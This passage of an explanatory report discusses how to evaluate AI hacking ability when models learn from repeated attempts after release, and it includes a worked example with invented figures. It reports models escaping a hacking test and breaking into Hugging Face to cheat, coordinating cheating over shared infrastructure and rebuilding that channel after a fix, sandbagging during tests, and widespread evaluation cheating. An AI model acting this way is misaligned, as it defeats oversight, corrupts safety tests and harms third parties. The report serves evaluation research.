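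The frameworks also focus mostly on attackers with little skill. The forum notes that the frameworks generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most harm. Those groups are also most able to pay for thousands of attempts, build realistic copies and train a model further. A threshold based on what a novice could do may therefore leave out much of the risk from learning after release.

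### Is one thorough test enough?

A developer could accept all of this and still argue that a single test is enough if the tester gives the model more tokens, better tools, more attempts and more training than any plausible attacker could. If the model still failed, learning after release wouldn't matter, because the test would already have included it. The gpt-oss study is close to such a test, and the small gains in hacking it found support the argument.

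Attackers can use methods that nobody knew about at the time of the test. For example, even a tester with an unlimited budget could have missed the change in memory handling that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Actual budgets are limited, and AISI's largest were too small to show the most some models could do. The Frontier Model Forum also mentions that a model might hide its abilities during a test, in which case extra resources might not reveal them.

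A thorough test can support a more limited claim, for example that the model stayed below a threshold with up to 100 million tokens and the best methods known in December 2026. That claim will weaken as methods improve. CSIS recommends repeating tests after material changes in a model's performance, and repeating them after a major improvement in harnesses would also make sense.

Repeating the test is most useful when the developer can act on the result. If a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. The developer can do neither once the weights are openly released, so the first test needs a wider safety margin. AISI found in July 2026 that leading open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the current gap holds, by the middle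 of 2027 anyone will be able to download and train a model about as good at hacking as the best closed models available now.

### Do capability scores say anything about harm?

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) raises the more basic objection that tests measure whether a model can do something harmful, while risk also depends on how often people would use it that way and how much damage they would do. To add to that risk, a model has to be cheaper, easier to use or harder to detect than attackers' existing methods, or let them reach many more victims.

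The main example is phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. Language models can write convincing phishing messages, yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reports in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT appeared. In the same period, another group recorded a sharp fall in phishing when a provider of free web addresses shut down. Writing the messages was probably never the main difficulty, so a better score at writing them would be weak evidence of harm.

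That is a good argument against treating a score as a measure of risk, but it applies less well to current hacking agents. Writing phishing messages is a small part of a crime, whereas an agent that completes a whole network attack carries out most of the crime itself. Real incidents have also occurred since Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a hacking test and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get information that helped them cheat. The break-in did not depend on a criminal deciding that the models were worth using.

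CSIS cites a timeline suggesting that the models had also adapted to being stopped. Weeks earlier, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaw and resumed training, but within days the agents had recreated their communication channel. They may have learned from the failure, or they may have searched again and found another route. The account isn't detailed enough to tell.

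It is still reasonable to doubt benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics have noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, although Anthropic had considered Mythos so dangerous that it launched a programme worth over $100 million to secure important software. Developers can take very different precautions with models that have the same scores, so they are evidently also relying on other evidence, or judging the same evidence differently.

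Lukošiūtė and Swanda want tests to include economic measures, and the number of attempts is one of the most useful. An attack that works once in 400 attempts at $50 each costs $20,000 per success and may set off hundreds of alerts. If learning cuts the number of attempts to four, a success costs $200 and the attack might go unnoticed. The model gets the same score for what it can eventually do in both cases, but far more criminals would be interested in the cheaper attack.

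### What an evaluator would report

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 50 hacking tasks. In half of the runs, every attempt starts afresh. In the other half, the model can read its notes on earlier failures and the error messages they produced. Each attempt has a budget of 5 million tokens, and these are the invented results:

| Attempts allowed per task | Solved with fresh starts | Solved with notes and error messages |
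|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 20% | 28% |
| 10 | 30% | 54% |

A conventional report might give only the 12% success rate. If the developer had promised extra safeguards for a model that could solve half the tasks, this model would seem well below that threshold, even though it exceeds it when given ten attempts and its notes.

The learning gain after ten attempts is the difference between the two columns, 24 percentage points. If the columns are treated as independent samples of 50 tasks each, the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 43 points, so the model probably learned something, but how much is very uncertain. The evaluator should also report that the score in the right-hand column was still rising when the test ended, so 54% is a low estimate of what the model could do with more attempts.

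Which row matters depends on the attack. If anyone can download the target program, the evaluator should use the bottom row and probably extend it. If the target is a network whose defenders usually respond after one or two failures, the top rows are more relevant, unless the attacker has a good copy of the network. The test should also give the model the feedback a real attacker would get. Someone attacking their own copy can read every error message, while someone attacking a live network may see only that the connection closed. In the Seq@K experiments, some models' scores depended heavily on this kind of difference.

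If outsiders could train the model further, the evaluator would repeat the whole table with a specially trained version and state how much the training cost. Wei recommends plotting the best result for each amount of spending, with separate curves for targets that reset after a failure and targets that don't. Armadin's Slater, quoted by Axios, similarly wants new tests to measure the effort and cost an attack requires.

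Evaluators also have to read the records of the successful attempts, because AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and a rising curve may partly reflect a model learning to exploit the test. They could then have the model attack new targets using its old notes. If most of the 24-point gain remained, the model would have learned something about hacking that an attacker could use elsewhere.

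Measuring all this costs more than measuring a single score. Testing 50 tasks under two conditions, with up to ten attempts each, could take a thousand attempts and 5 billion tokens. At the 25 cents per million tokens assumed earlier, that would cost at most $1,250, excluding any extra training or defended networks. AISI has released a tool called optstop that ends testing once estimates are precise or stable enough. This could reduce the cost, but a precise estimate of success after three attempts doesn't show what would happen after 30.
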